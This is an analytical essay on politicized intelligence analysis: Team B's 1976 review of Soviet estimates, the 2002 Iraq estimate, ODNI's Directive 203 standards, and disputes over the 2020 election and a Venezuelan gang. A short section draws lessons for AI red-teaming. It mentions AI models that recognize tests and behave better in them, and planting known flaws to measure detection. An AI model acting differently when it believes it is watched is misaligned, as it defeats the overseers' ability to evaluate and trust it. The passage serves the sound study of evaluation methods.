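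The CIA's director, William Colby, resisted, writing to the board that he worried Ford might get "a very erroneous impression" of how accurate and serious the estimates were (letter filed with Colby, 1975, *Briefing Notes, Soviet Forces for Intercontinental Conflict Through the Mid-1980s*). Ford dismissed Colby in November 1975 over other matters. Colby's successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed to the experiment in 1976.

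*Letter From the Chairman of the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board*, which Cherne sent to Bush, sets out the ground rules. One of Bush's own staff had drafted it, and Bush approved the draft with the words "let her fly!!" Three outside panels, the B Teams, would each take one subject and see the same secret data as the regular analysts, the A Team. The two sides would then defend their drafts to each other without seeking a compromise.

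Bush was to choose the B Teams in consultation with a committee of the board. Foster, one of the people who had complained about the estimates, was on that committee and so helped to choose their reviewers. The rules required expertise and security clearances but not a range of opinions.

### A panel chosen for its views

Two of the panels studied technical subjects, Soviet missile accuracy and Soviet defenses against low-flying aircraft. The third studied Soviet aims and is the one people usually mean by "Team B". Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia, led it. The panel first met on August 18, 1976, according to the CIA's *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), and had twelve weeks to read the material and write a draft.

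Team B's members acknowledged in their report, the CIA's *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that officials had picked them from analysts "known to take a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the agencies did. The CIA's official summary, *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, likewise describes them as "selected by design" from the critics.

The panel's assignment was as one-sided as its membership. It had to determine whether "a good case could be made" that Soviet aims were more ambitious and threatening than the estimates indicated and, if so, explain why the estimates were unsatisfactory. No panel had to check whether the estimates exaggerated the threat.

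In *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* (1978), the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence accepted outside review as legitimate but concluded that the make-up of the panel on Soviet aims had "predetermined" the outcome. It also blamed the agencies for sending relatively junior specialists to argue with famous and articulate opponents. The committee was much happier with the two technical panels, which had a real exchange with the regular analysts and "clearly made a constructive contribution".

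Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat on the committee, went further and called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the estimate bleaker. He pointed out that the A Team already had internal dissent and that the Defense Department had more people on it than either the CIA or the State Department.

### How Team B reasoned

Pipes and his colleagues argued that the CIA paid too much attention to hard data, such as satellite photographs of missiles, and too little to what Soviet leaders said and wrote about war. Photographs show what a country has built but not why. Team B thought analysts had filled that gap by unconsciously assuming that Soviet leaders wanted what American leaders would want in their place, a habit it called "mirror-imaging". Americans mostly saw nuclear war as mutual suicide, so the analysts assumed that the Soviet Union wanted weapons only to deter an attack. Team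 B thought Soviet leaders intended to be able to fight and win a nuclear war.

Mirror-imaging is a real danger, and the panel's warning about it is probably its most lasting contribution. But showing that the CIA had no good evidence for a defensive Soviet motive doesn't show that the motive was offensive. Team B drew that conclusion from Soviet doctrine, the country's history, and the size of its military programs.

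Soviet defense spending was one of Team B's main pieces of evidence. In the spring of 1976 the CIA had doubled its estimate of that spending, and Team B took the new figure as proof that the military had priority for Soviet resources. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, himself a hawk, had given Ford a different explanation in May. He said the United States had underestimated Soviet spending and overestimated Soviet efficiency, "and it makes no difference in their force strength". The Soviet Union had spent more than the CIA previously thought on the same weapons.

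Team B's weakest argument was about submarines. American missile submarines were the hardest part of the nuclear force to destroy, because the Soviet navy couldn't find them in the open ocean. According to the estimates, it had little chance of learning to do so within ten years. Team B saw heavy Soviet research into detection methods that didn't rely on sound, and found the lack of any working system "difficult to understand". It suggested that the Soviet Union might already have deployed some without the Americans noticing.

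A little probability shows what is wrong with this. Let p be the chance, before anyone looks, that a hidden system exists, and let d be the chance that American intelligence would have spotted it by now if it did. If nobody has spotted anything, the chance that the system exists becomes

p(1 − d) / (1 − pd)

If p is 30% and d is 50%, the result is about 18%. If the system is so well hidden that d is zero, the result stays at 30%, and no value of d can raise it above p. Heavy spending on research was a good reason to start with a higher p, but the failure to find a system could not raise the probability further.

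Team B had a point when it complained that American analysts understood little of the technology. If they did understand little, finding nothing was weak evidence that nothing was there, and a flat ten-year forecast was too confident. Team B asked for a new review by scientists of "indisputable neutrality", although nobody had required neutrality of Team B's own members.

### What the Soviet Union really had

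Team B also forecast that the Soviet Union would have built "perhaps 500" Backfires, a new bomber, by early 1984. About 20 were in service when Team B wrote, so Soviet factories would have needed to build roughly 65 a year. The Space Review's *The Backfire bomber controversy* puts peak production at about 30 a year and the number in 1984 at 235. The total came close to 500 only when production ended in 1993.

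The Backfire's range mattered because it determined whether the bomber could reach the United States. Team B did not estimate the range itself and argued that it mattered less because the aircraft could refuel in the air. But the Soviet Union had few tankers and never built enough for such missions.

| Question | American view in the 1970s | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Backfires by 1984 | Team B: perhaps 500 | 235 |
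| Backfire range without refueling | Air Force: 5,400 nautical miles; CIA: 3,525–4,150 | 3,700 nautical miles |
| Accuracy of the Soviet multiple-warhead missiles deployed from 1974 | 470 meters before the B Team exercise; about 400 after it | 650–700 meters |
| Accuracy of their successors | 220–280 meters | 350–430 meters |
| Systems for finding American submarines | Team B: possibly already deployed | None known that could reliably find them in the open ocean |

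The Air Force's intelligence chief, Major General George Keegan, strongly defended the service's figure and also briefed Team B. The Space Review recounts a story that an engineer at McDonnell Douglas, the aircraft company that analyzed the Backfire for the CIA, told the aviation writer Bill Sweetman. According to the engineer, Keegan threatened to interfere with the company's F-15 fighter contract unless it changed its numbers, and its chief executive refused. If true, this was crude, direct pressure, but the story rests on one person's recollection.

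The panel on missile accuracy is the more surprising case. Senators praised its work in 1978, and its procedure was better than that of the panel on Soviet aims. *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (Podvig, 2008) compared the American estimates with the papers of a Soviet defense official. Before the exercise, American analysts had put the accuracy of the new missiles at no better than about 470 meters, meaning that half the warheads would land within that distance of the target. The panel challenged this, and later estimates generally assumed about 400 meters. The true figure was 650 to 700 meters, so the regular analysts had already overrated the missiles, and their estimates moved further from the truth after the exercise.

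Accuracy matters so much because warheads have to land very close to a hardened missile silo to destroy it. If a warhead destroys any silo within a distance R, and c is the accuracy figure, the chance of a kill is roughly

1 − 0.5^((R/c)²)

If R is, for illustration, 400 meters, the chance is about 40% under the old American estimate, 50% under the revised one, and 20% with an accuracy of 700 meters. By 1981, American intelligence believed that a Soviet attack could destroy 75% to 80% of American Minuteman missile silos. Podvig calculates that the Soviet force barely reached that level in 1991, the year the Soviet Union collapsed.

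The technical panel's balanced discussion didn't guarantee a better answer. Everyone in the experiment was working on the theory that the CIA had been too relaxed, so nobody was assigned to check whether it had been too alarmed.

Claims about Soviet aims are harder to check than claims about bombers. According to the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, virtually all the officials interviewed said they had thought the United States was preparing a first strike. Retired officers have a reason to describe their old plans as defensive, but Podvig's documents support their account. The documents show large efforts to make missiles survive an attack and only modest ones to make them accurate enough for a first strike. Podvig adds that Soviet programs were not benign, and that they grew mainly because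 nobody in Moscow could restrain the military industry.

### The defense of Team B

Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, another Democrat on the committee, had a serious reply to the charge of bias. He argued that the experiment was meant to find out why the estimates had gone wrong, so it made sense to choose people who had disagreed with them. He thought it would have been just as reasonable in 1962 to choose skeptics of the "missile gap", an earlier belief that the Soviet Union was ahead in missiles. He also said that any panel of critics will look biased to those it criticizes.

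The estimates had been wrong. Senator Malcolm Wallop, a Republican, recalled that the agencies had first expected the Soviet Union not to match the number of American missiles and then, when it did, not to go far beyond that number. They were wrong both times. Wallop also found a real weakness in the committee's report, which declined to judge which side was right about the Soviet Union. He thought no one could assess the quality of an estimate without asking whether it was accurate.

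Pipes defended the exercise ten years later in Commentary's *Team B: The Reality Behind the Myth* (1986). He linked it to a shift in American strategy away from the doctrine that each side stays safe because both can destroy the other. A senior official at the council that oversees the estimates sent the essay to all its national intelligence officers as "fascinating reading". Team B still has defenders. According to the National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025), several pitfalls that Team B identified, including mirror-imaging, continue to distort American assessments of adversaries.

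Team B's influence isn't evidence that it was right, though. Moynihan himself proposed a better standard, which was how well each line of argument "has predicted and explained recent events". By that standard, the agencies of the 1960s did badly on missile numbers, and Team B did badly on bombers and probably on Soviet aims.

A one-sided panel can still be useful, as a lawyer is, if someone argues the other side and the audience knows which side each represents. Readers inside the government could learn from the first pages of Team B's report how officials had selected the panel. The public heard about its conclusions through leaks to the press in December 1976, which the Senate committee called garbled and one-sided. The committee recommended more outside reviews, by panels with a broad range of views.

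### The October 2002 estimate on Iraq

President George W. Bush, whose father had approved Team B, didn't ask for an estimate of Iraq's weapons before making his case for war. Democratic senators requested one in September 2002, shortly before Congress voted on the use of force, and the intelligence agencies wrote it in about three weeks. They judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear program. They thought it would probably have a nuclear weapon by the end of the decade if nobody stopped it. After the invasion, American inspectors found no stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear program in 1991.

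The nuclear judgment relied heavily on a shipment of aluminum tubes. Iraq had been trying to buy tens of thousands of them, made to strict specifications, and CIA analysts thought they were for centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The government's centrifuge experts at the Energy Department disagreed. They pointed out that the tubes matched ones Iraq had already used for artillery rockets and would make poor centrifuge parts.

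The State Department's intelligence bureau accepted this and also dissented from the main conclusion, because it saw no convincing case that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The Energy Department's intelligence office was right about the tubes but agreed with the majority, based on other evidence, that Iraq was rebuilding the program. Air Force intelligence doubted that Iraq was developing drones mainly to spread chemical and biological agents.

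A careful reader of the classified estimate could find all these dissents. The public version, which the CIA released a few days later, left out much of the hedging and did not name the agencies that disagreed. Most members of Congress could have read the full text in a secure room, but few did.

The analysts also repeated Team B's mistake about missing evidence. Iraq had concealed weapons programs before 1991, so when the analysts found little in 2002, they tended to attribute this to Iraqi deception. That history was a good reason to think a search might miss something, which justified a low d in the formula above, but finding nothing still could not make hidden weapons more likely.

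### Direct and indirect pressure

The Senate Intelligence Committee reported in 2004 that the available intelligence did not support most of the estimate's major judgments, but it found no evidence that officials had tried to make analysts change their views on Iraq's weapons. In 2005 the Robb-Silberman commission, which Bush appointed, called the agencies "dead wrong" and also found no evidence of such pressure. The analysts who had worked on Iraqi weapons all told the commission that politics had never made them alter a judgment. The commission did concede that the atmosphere had discouraged doubt, and its mandate did not cover how policymakers had used the intelligence.

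Both inquiries relied heavily on asking analysts whether anyone had pressured them. Interviews are a good way to find orders or threats, but a poor way to find indirect pressure. Paul Pillar, the senior intelligence officer for the region at the time, argues that the White House steered the work indirectly, by asking repeatedly about some subjects and never about others. Joshua Rovner points to a change in the estimates themselves. Earlier ones had expressed suspicion about Iraq's weapons with many caveats, most of which disappeared in 2002, after the White House had publicly committed itself.

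The error has other explanations. Intelligence services in France and Germany, whose governments opposed the war, also suspected that Iraq had banned weapons. American analysts had badly underestimated Iraq's nuclear program before 1991 and didn't want to do so again. They also had some new reports, including one from an Iraqi defector who turned out to have made up his account. An analyst in a neutral office might well have made the same mistake, though perhaps with less confidence.

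Officials pressed the CIA at least as hard on whether Iraq was working with al-Qaeda as they did on weapons, which allows a rough comparison. According to Democratic members of the Senate committee, the CIA's own ombudsman called the "hammering" the worst he had seen in his 32-year career. The analysts still maintained that the two had no working alliance.

Repeated questions don't always produce the desired answer. The analysts resisted pressure over al-Qaeda, where it went against what they already believed. They already tended to agree with the White House about Iraq's weapons, so nobody had to change their mind, and the pressure may only have removed their doubts. If so, they were honest when they said they had not altered a judgment. Two examples can't prove this explanation, but it fits the inquiries' findings and Pillar's account.

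Accusations of indirect pressure can come from any political side. In 1976, Team B accused the same agencies of playing down Soviet programs to suit arms control talks. On missile defense it saw "a strong circumstantial case", because the estimates had shifted with American policy while the evidence, it said, had not. It admitted that it could not show that anyone had dictated a judgment. Rovner and Team B both looked for conclusions that changed with policy when the evidence had not changed, which is probably the best test available to outsiders.

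### The analysis officials wanted, and the analysis they didn't

When the CIA would not confirm an alliance between Iraq and al-Qaeda, some Pentagon officials argued that there was one without the agency's support. Staff working for Douglas Feith, the department's head of policy, went through the raw intelligence and assembled their own account. Paul Wolfowitz, a former adviser to Team B, was now deputy defense secretary. In the summer of 2002, Feith's staff presented their findings to Rumsfeld, who was defense secretary again, to the CIA's director, and to White House officials. They showed the White House a slide criticizing the CIA's methods but left it out of the presentation to the CIA's director.

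The Pentagon's inspector general concluded in 2007 that this work was legal but inappropriate, partly because the staff had not made clear how far their conclusions differed from the agencies' consensus. Feith replied that policy officials must be free to challenge intelligence. He was right, and the senators who defended Team B would have agreed, but the agencies can't answer a criticism they haven't seen. Team B at least had to hand over its draft and defend it in front of the analysts it criticized.

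Few officials paid attention to what would follow an invasion, which turned out to matter more than the weapons question. In January 2003, Pillar's office completed two assessments of the likely aftermath. The analysts expected a long and difficult transition in a deeply divided country, with a serious risk of violence between its communities, and thought al-Qaeda might exploit the situation. Pillar had started this work himself, and it had no visible effect on the plans for war. When the Senate committee published the assessments in 2007, much of what they warned of had happened. Leaders had ignored this mostly accurate work while repeatedly asking about Iraq's weapons, which the agencies got badly wrong.

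### How far the comparison holds for AI testing

A government could choose an AI red team the way Ford's advisers chose Team B, by picking testers with known views and giving them a one-sided question. CAISI's measure of Chinese Communist Party narratives resembles this because it tests for one government's propaganda and uses American models as the baseline.

But a biased AI tester can still produce a reliable finding. If someone who dislikes a company gets its chatbot to explain how to make a nerve agent, the chatbot has that flaw, and another tester can repeat the attack. Team B's view of Soviet aims, by contrast, depended on its members' judgment. In AI testing, bias is likely to do the most harm when testers choose what to look for, and in subjects such as political slant, where scoring is a matter of opinion.

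AI testers can also correct mistakes much faster than intelligence analysts could. It took about eight years to disprove the forecast of 500 Backfires and three decades to get the Soviet accuracy figures. Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and rerun a published test within days. A laboratory can also run the same model a thousand times and change one thing at a time, which the CIA could not do with the Soviet Union.

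AI laboratories can measure d, the chance of spotting something that is really there, by training a known flaw into a copy of a model and seeing how many testers find it without being told what it is. American intelligence could not run a comparable test of whether its analysts would notice a secret Soviet submarine detector.

This matters for models that recognize tests and behave better in them. A tester who takes every clean result as proof that the model is hiding something repeats Team B's argument about submarines. The suspicion is reasonable, but the tester should look for evidence that could count against it, for example by disguising some tests as ordinary work and comparing the model's behavior in those with its behavior in obvious tests.

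These advantages depend on access, which outsiders often lack. Companies also replace their models quickly, so unpublished results, like those from Arlington, can become impossible to check.

AI testers are in one respect in a weaker position than the CIA was, because CAISI needs a company's consent to examine an unreleased model, while American satellites photographed Soviet bombers without Soviet consent. Retesting also can't show what next year's models will do or how people will use them, so testers have to answer those questions with the kind of judgment that failed in 1976 and 2002. Retesting doesn't help with questions that nobody asks either, such as those omitted from the White House's 2026 hacking benchmark.

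## The rules that protect American intelligence analysts, and two tests of them

After the September 11 attacks and the mistaken Iraq estimate, Congress tried to protect the independence of intelligence analysts by law. The *Intelligence Reform and Terrorism Prevention Act of 2004* created a director of national intelligence to oversee the CIA and the other agencies, and required the director to set up several checks on the quality and honesty of their work. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) then added more detailed rules. Two later disputes tested these protections, the first over Russian and Chinese meddling in the 2020 election and the second over a Venezuelan gang.

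### What the law requires

Section 1017 of the law covers "alternative analysis", which Congress noted is commonly called "red-team analysis". In intelligence work this means looking for other ways to read the evidence, not attacking a system. The director must make someone responsible for ensuring that the agencies do it. Team B was a single, one-sided exercise, whereas section 1017 makes alternative analysis a standing duty and doesn't favor either direction. But the duty applies only "as appropriate", so the agencies have much freedom to decide when they need it.

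Under section 1019, the director must also put someone in charge of making sure that finished reports are timely, objective, independent of political considerations, based on all available sources and properly reasoned. This person can supervise analysis in general but can't help produce any report, so they never review their own work. Each year they examine reports on selected subjects in detail, checking whether the analysts described how reliable their sources were, stated their uncertainty, separated evidence from assumptions and considered other explanations.

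Section 1020 requires the director to name someone in ODNI, known as the analytic ombudsman, to whom analysts can complain. The ombudsman can counsel analysts, arbitrate disputes, make recommendations and open inquiries into "real or perceived" politicization. Section 1020 doesn't give the ombudsman the power to stop a report or punish an official who distorted it.

### Directive 203

ODNI turned these duties into working rules in Intelligence Community Directive 203, first issued in 2007. The current version, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), repeats the law's requirements as five standards, the last of which consists of nine rules of "tradecraft", the profession's word for its methods. Analysts have to:

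1. describe the quality and credibility of their sources and methods;
2. express and explain their uncertainty;
3. separate the evidence from their own assumptions and judgments;
4. consider alternative explanations;
5. address what the findings mean for their readers;
6. argue clearly and put the main message first;
7. explain whether a judgment differs from earlier ones;
8. make the most accurate judgments they can, without avoiding hard ones for fear of being wrong;
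9. use charts and other visuals where they help.

The rule on uncertainty comes with a fixed vocabulary. "Very unlikely" means a chance of 5% to 20%, "likely" or "probable" means 55% to 80%, and "almost certain" means 95% to 99%. Analysts may also state how confident they are in the basis for a judgment, but not in the same sentence as its likelihood, because readers confuse the two. For example, someone who has examined a coin carefully can be highly confident that it has an even chance of landing heads.

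The standard on political independence forbids analysts from shaping a judgment to support any policy or audience. Analysts therefore may not slant a judgment because a president favors a policy or because they dislike one themselves.

Agencies recorded dissent before the directive existed, and the Iraq estimate contained several examples. The seventh tradecraft rule now requires agencies to tell their readers about significant differences in judgment.

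The directive also includes rules meant to make the ombudsman independent. The ombudsman holds no other job in ODNI and keeps complaints confidential, except in cases such as serious misconduct. A CIA analyst must normally complain inside the CIA first, but can go straight to ODNI's ombudsman if the complaint wouldn't stay confidential there.

But the ombudsman still works for the people an analyst might complain about. The post reports to a deputy of the director of national intelligence (DNI). Barry Zulauf, who became ombudsman in 2018, describes his selection in *Safeguarding Objectivity in Intelligence Analysis* as "a direct appointment by the DNI".

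### What Congress gets to see

Congress has gradually required less information about the quality reviews. The notes to the U.S. Code's *Assignment of responsibilities relating to analytic integrity* (2004) show that ODNI originally had to send lawmakers a yearly report on the reviews. In 2019, Congress replaced the report with a briefing, and in December 2025 it dropped the briefing too. Directive 203 still requires a deputy director to prepare the findings for Congress, though a director can rewrite that requirement.

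The December 2025 law also added a yearly survey of intelligence staff about the objectivity of analysis. An anonymous survey might pick up indirect pressure that nobody would report to a superior, but the amended section doesn't require anyone to send Congress the results.

Another law, from December 2022, requires yearly training in the standards, including how to report politicization. It also requires the director to tell Congress every February how many complaints the ombudsmen received, what they were about and which reports they concerned. That requirement expires in December 2027.

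### Whether the standards improve analysis

It is hard to tell whether these rules have made American intelligence more accurate. Burgman, Marcoci and Vercammen (2018), in *ODNI as an analytic ombudsman*, point out that Directive 203 depends on three assumptions: that people can apply the standards consistently, that the standards capture the main elements of good reasoning, and that good reasoning leads to more accurate judgments.

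The last assumption needs testing, because an analyst can reason well from bad sources, and a careless one can guess right. Researchers could collect many judgments and compare them with what happened. If analysts called 100 events "likely", between 55 and 80 of them should have occurred. Researchers would also have to check whether judgments in reports that scored well on tradecraft came true more often than those in reports that scored badly. Outsiders can't do this while most of the reports are classified, and it may never be clear whether some judgments, such as those about a foreign leader's intentions, were right.

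The standards probably make mistakes easier to find. A reader who knows that a claim rests on one defector can ask about the defector. But this helps only if somebody reads the report critically, and it helps little if analysts were pressured during drafting and the final text doesn't show it.

### The 2020 election: two sets of definitions

On October 29, 2020, five days before the presidential election, the leaders of the Senate Intelligence Committee asked Zulauf for an independent review of possible politicization in reports on election threats. He had already begun one because ombudsmen at three agencies had brought him complaints. In his January 6, 2021 report for ODNI (2021), he concluded that "there was politicization from above and below".

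He traced much of the trouble to analysts of Russia and analysts of China using the words "influence" and "interference" differently. The National Intelligence Council, a group of senior analysts in ODNI that produces joint assessments for the agencies, had published definitions for Russia in 2017 but had none for China. Few people outside the election specialists seemed to know about the Russian definitions.

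Suppose the Russian and Chinese governments both secretly paid for posts attacking the same candidate. Russia analysts might call this election influence, while China analysts might call it ordinary lobbying. A reader comparing the two reports would conclude that only Russia had meddled. An AI tester would create the same problem by scoring two companies' models with different criteria.

Policymakers noticed that the reports on Russia and China differed in number, frequency and confidence, even where the activities looked similar to them. Zulauf thought the difference was unintentional and came from how the two groups collected and interpreted information. So the officials who asked hard questions had found a real flaw, and he thought some of the changes ODNI's leaders made in response were "probably justified". But the leaders often didn't explain those changes, and analysts assumed the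 worst.

### Russia: pressure from above

Analysts who worked on Russia told Zulauf that they had clear and credible evidence of election influence, but that managers slowed their work or were reluctant to show it to policymakers who didn't welcome it. He documented three main episodes.

Zulauf thought the worst was a set of talking points for a briefing on March 10, 2020. They drew selectively on existing intelligence and differed in substance from what the agencies thought. Experienced officers were reluctant to deliver them. He couldn't find anyone who admitted to writing them, though most officials told him that ODNI staff and the acting director, Richard Grenell, had shaped them.

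The second test was a council memo published that May. Analysts from many agencies had broadly agreed on an early draft. The council's chair then rewrote it to open with what the agencies didn't know, and analysts complained that this buried the warning. The chair replied that laying out the unknowns was good tradecraft. Directive 203 partly supports both sides, since it tells authors to identify gaps in their knowledge and to put the main message first.

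Grenell then held the memo for weeks, and it went through editing that Zulauf said appeared "politically motivated". When it came out, it differed sharply from what the agencies were reporting elsewhere. Zulauf had emails documenting the delay, which he treated as a breach of the timeliness standard. Such a breach is easier to prove than a bad motive because it depends mainly on dates.

The third was an August assessment, for which the council's acting chair had staff use language from early 2020 that was technically accurate but out of date. Analysts claimed the council's leaders weakened the conclusions on Russia and played up China. John Ratcliffe, who had replaced Grenell as director, insisted on including material about China although he knew analysts disagreed.

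Ratcliffe told Zulauf that he had based his view on the intelligence, and that a leader who asks questions about a report isn't necessarily politicizing it. Zulauf partly agreed. He thought a director, like anyone else, could reach an analytic conclusion if the evidence supported it, but had to make clear in public when he was giving his own opinion rather than the agencies' agreed judgment.

### China: pressure from below

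Analysts of China had the opposite problem. They seemed hesitant to call Chinese activity interference, and reluctant to have their work brought forward, because they tended to disagree with the Trump administration's policies and didn't want their analysis to support those policies. Zulauf concluded that this would violate the standard on political independence.

Some of their superiors also resisted a minority view. In October 2020, two of the council's national intelligence officers, who each lead the work on one subject, wrote a memo arguing that China might be trying to influence the election. CIA managers pressed officers to withdraw their support for it, including some who were on loan from the CIA and would eventually have to return. The council published the memo anyway, so the duty to consider alternatives had some effect, though the two officers who wrote it had to fight for it.

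Zulauf thought the memory of Iraq had contributed. Analysts remembered how officials had pressed for a case for war in 2003 and reacted strongly when they thought it was happening again. Some may have lost their objectivity because they felt they had to fight to stop others from misusing their work.

Zulauf's findings have limits. He relied on interviews, some anonymous, and on documents and emails. He didn't interview Grenell, who had left ODNI and was therefore outside his authority. This is a serious gap in the system, because a temporary director can avoid the ombudsman's questions by leaving. Zulauf also reported that no ODNI official had described an edit in openly political terms, so his conclusions about motive are partly inference.

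In a formal quality review, ODNI's evaluators checked the election reports from January to October 2020 against the directive and found no politicization or lack of objectivity. Zulauf explained that signs of politicization would appear in the editing behind the scenes, which the evaluators hadn't examined. That weakens the assumption that the standards capture what matters. A report can cite its sources properly and state its uncertainty but still reach readers too late, or in a version that stresses the wrong country.

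### What the report changed

Ratcliffe accepted Zulauf's recommendations. They called for written instructions in place of unexplained orders from ODNI, a ban on intimidating dissenters, more training, and staff exchanges between the Russia and China teams to make their definitions more consistent. But Ratcliffe left office two weeks later, and the report had arrived two months after the election, too late to correct what policymakers had read during the campaign.

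ODNI's *Foreign Threats to the 2020 US Federal Elections*, the joint assessment released in March 2021, did record a disagreement. The majority judged that China hadn't tried to change the election's outcome, but the national intelligence officer for cyber judged that China took some steps to undermine Trump's reelection. Ratcliffe had complained in January that the assessment gave a "false impression" that this officer was alone, according to The Washington Times (2021). The released version still attributed the minority view only to that officer, so readers couldn't tell how many people shared it.

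Two later changes resemble Zulauf's advice, though his report may not have caused them. In 2022, Congress required the yearly training, and ODNI put its ombudsman at the head of the agencies' ombudsmen.

People outside the agencies often used only the half of the report that suited them. The headline of the Washington Examiner's *Intelligence analysts downplayed Chinese election influence to avoid supporting Trump policies* covers the China findings but not the pressure over Russia. The argument returned in March 2026, when AllSides' *US intel hid Chinese 2020 election meddling from Trump* relayed a report of previously unpublished comments from Zulauf's inquiry, according to which analysts didn't want "that vulgarian in the Oval Office" to use their work. If the quotation is accurate, the case against the China analysts is stronger than the version published in 2021 showed.

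### The Venezuelan gang

The second dispute began in March 2025, when Trump invoked the Alien Enemies Act, a wartime law from 1798, to speed up deportations of alleged members of Tren de Aragua. The gang formed in a Venezuelan prison around 2007 and later spread to other countries. The government's legal justification for the deportations relied on Trump's claim that Venezuela's leader, Nicolás Maduro, controlled the gang.

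The intelligence agencies had reached a different conclusion in an assessment dated February 26. Joe Kent, acting chief of staff to Tulsi Gabbard, the new director of national intelligence, asked for another. In a March 24 email, he acknowledged that Venezuela's government might not have specifically directed the gang's activities, according to Reuters' *US official's email on gang assessment sparks concern inside intel agencies* (2025). But he thought the search for direct links had obscured the obvious, and he wanted an assessment that "reflects basic common sense", quoted in NDTV's *Why An Email By US Intel Chief's Aide On Venezuelan Gang Raised Concern*.

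CSIS's *What's Normal—and What's Not—About ODNI's Request* notes that officials can request a new assessment for legitimate or political reasons. A director might reasonably want one because new evidence has come in or an important decision depends on it. Kent's complaint about direct links was at least about evidence. A government can encourage a gang without giving it orders, and analysts can set the standard of proof too high.

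Kent gave a different reason on April 3. In an email published by Savage, Barnes and Haberman, he told intelligence officials, "We need to do some rewriting", so that nobody could use the document against Gabbard or the president. That reason is unrelated to whether the assessment was right. Directive 203 forbids analysts to shape a judgment to serve an agenda, and protecting two officials from criticism is an agenda. The email is unusually direct evidence because Kent wrote down his purpose, whereas Pillar and Rovner had to infer indirect pressure from patterns in questions and conclusions.

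### What the analysts wrote

The analysts produced a new memo on April 7 and kept their main finding that Venezuela's government "probably does not have a policy of cooperating" with the gang and was not directing its operations in the United States, according to text quoted by the Miami Herald. They based this on Venezuelan police actions that treated the gang as a threat, the government's mixed record of cooperating with and confronting armed groups, and the gang's loose structure. They also thought some officials might tolerate the gang or work with it, Michigan Public reported.

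Directive 203 defines "probably" as a 55% to 80% chance. The analysts therefore left a 20% to 45% chance that the president was right and Venezuela did have such a policy.

The National Intelligence Council's *Venezuela* (2025) says it is "highly unlikely" that the gang coordinates large volumes of migrant smuggling. The directive's table allows "very unlikely" or "highly improbable", but not "highly unlikely". The slip is minor, but it suggests that even experienced authors don't always follow the standards.

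Newspapers reported the finding in April. Gabbard replied that leakers had "twisted and manipulated" the intelligence to convey the opposite, and that ODNI fully backed the assessment that the gang was acting with Maduro's support, according to RealClearWorld's *U.S. Intel* (2025). On May 5, ODNI released a redacted copy of the memo after a public records request from the Freedom of the Press Foundation. The copy showed that the newspapers had described the memo correctly.

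The foundation cites a New York Times report that Kent had favored the release because he thought the memo helped the administration. If so, the memo became public partly because an official misread it. The right to request records was essential, but officials have broad grounds for withholding intelligence. An official who read the memo as the newspapers did might have fought harder to keep it secret.

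### The dismissals

In mid-May, Gabbard fired the council's two top officials, according to The Honest Broker's *The Politicization of Intelligence* (2025). The administration said it was removing officials who had politicized intelligence. In April, Gabbard had already described "rooting out this politicization" as something Trump had promised and voters had wanted.

The argument has some merit. Zulauf had found in 2021 that some analysts let their dislike of Trump's policies affect their work, and a director who discovers such conduct should act on it. Elected leaders also need senior officials they can trust. But in her April statement, Gabbard accused leakers, not the people who wrote the assessment, and identified no fault in its reasoning. The administration hasn't published an inquiry into the two officials comparable to Zulauf's, so outsiders can't tell whether they were removed for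 being biased or for being accurate.

The order of events supports the second explanation. Kent asked for a rewrite, the council kept its conclusion, the memo became public, and the council's leaders lost their jobs within about two weeks. This isn't proof, because Gabbard may have had other reasons for removing them. Even so, analysts elsewhere in the agencies could easily conclude that the two officials were removed because of the assessment, and that belief would be enough to make those analysts more cautious.

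An FBI report later contradicted the council's assessment, according to the Miami Herald. The council may have been wrong, or the two organizations may have weighed the evidence differently. Directive 203's remedy for such disagreements is to show the reader both views. It doesn't treat a disputed conclusion as misconduct, but it also doesn't protect a council leader from dismissal.

### The director's office by late 2026

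ODNI changed directors twice in the summer of 2026. After Gabbard left, Trump chose Bill Pulte, a political ally, as acting director, which caused a backlash. McDaniel (2026), in *Trump names Jay Clayton to serve as director of national intelligence*, reports that the dispute doomed efforts to renew an important intelligence tool. On June 11 Trump named Clayton, a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, as his permanent choice, but Pulte still served as acting director for several weeks.

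Two senior Democrats, Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner, warned Pulte about staff cuts, according to *Lawmakers warn acting DNI against workforce shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). In less than a week, Pulte had removed roughly 50 career and political staff, and a deputy director was also out, according to *ODNI deputy director pushed out amid Pulte shakeup* (DiMolfetta, 2026). As acting director, Pulte had not needed a Senate vote to take the post.

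Clayton took over in early August (Addington, 2026, *Jay Clayton Sworn in as Director of National Intelligence*). *Secret Chaos Inside Trump's Spy Agency Exposed* (Palmer, 2026) reported that by late October he had introduced sweeping changes to undo the work of Gabbard and Pulte. How these changes affect the council or the ombudsman isn't publicly clear. Clayton may repair some of the damage, but a successor could undo his changes just as quickly. Since October he has also led Trump's Super Intelligence Force, so the same official is now involved in both intelligence and AI policy.

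The written rules barely changed during this period. As of August 2026, ODNI's *IC Analytic Standards* still presented the directive as the basis for unbiased intelligence and noted that the director had reapproved the standards in June 2023.

Staff were less confident. Surveyed CIA employees expressed concern about the objectivity of analysis, according to Raw Story's *CIA staffers secretly admit they're scared by Trump's impact on agency* (2026), a summary of a report in The Atlantic. The survey doesn't show how many reports, if any, were altered. Curlee, the former CIA analyst, argues that firings and canceled security clearances have taught her former colleagues that only silence will protect their jobs. Himes claims there is "absolutely evidence" that analysts hesitate to write on topics they think might be controversial, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US spy agencies to be investigated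 over Donald Trump handling, Democrats say*. He hasn't made that evidence public, and it is hard to count reports that analysts chose not to write.

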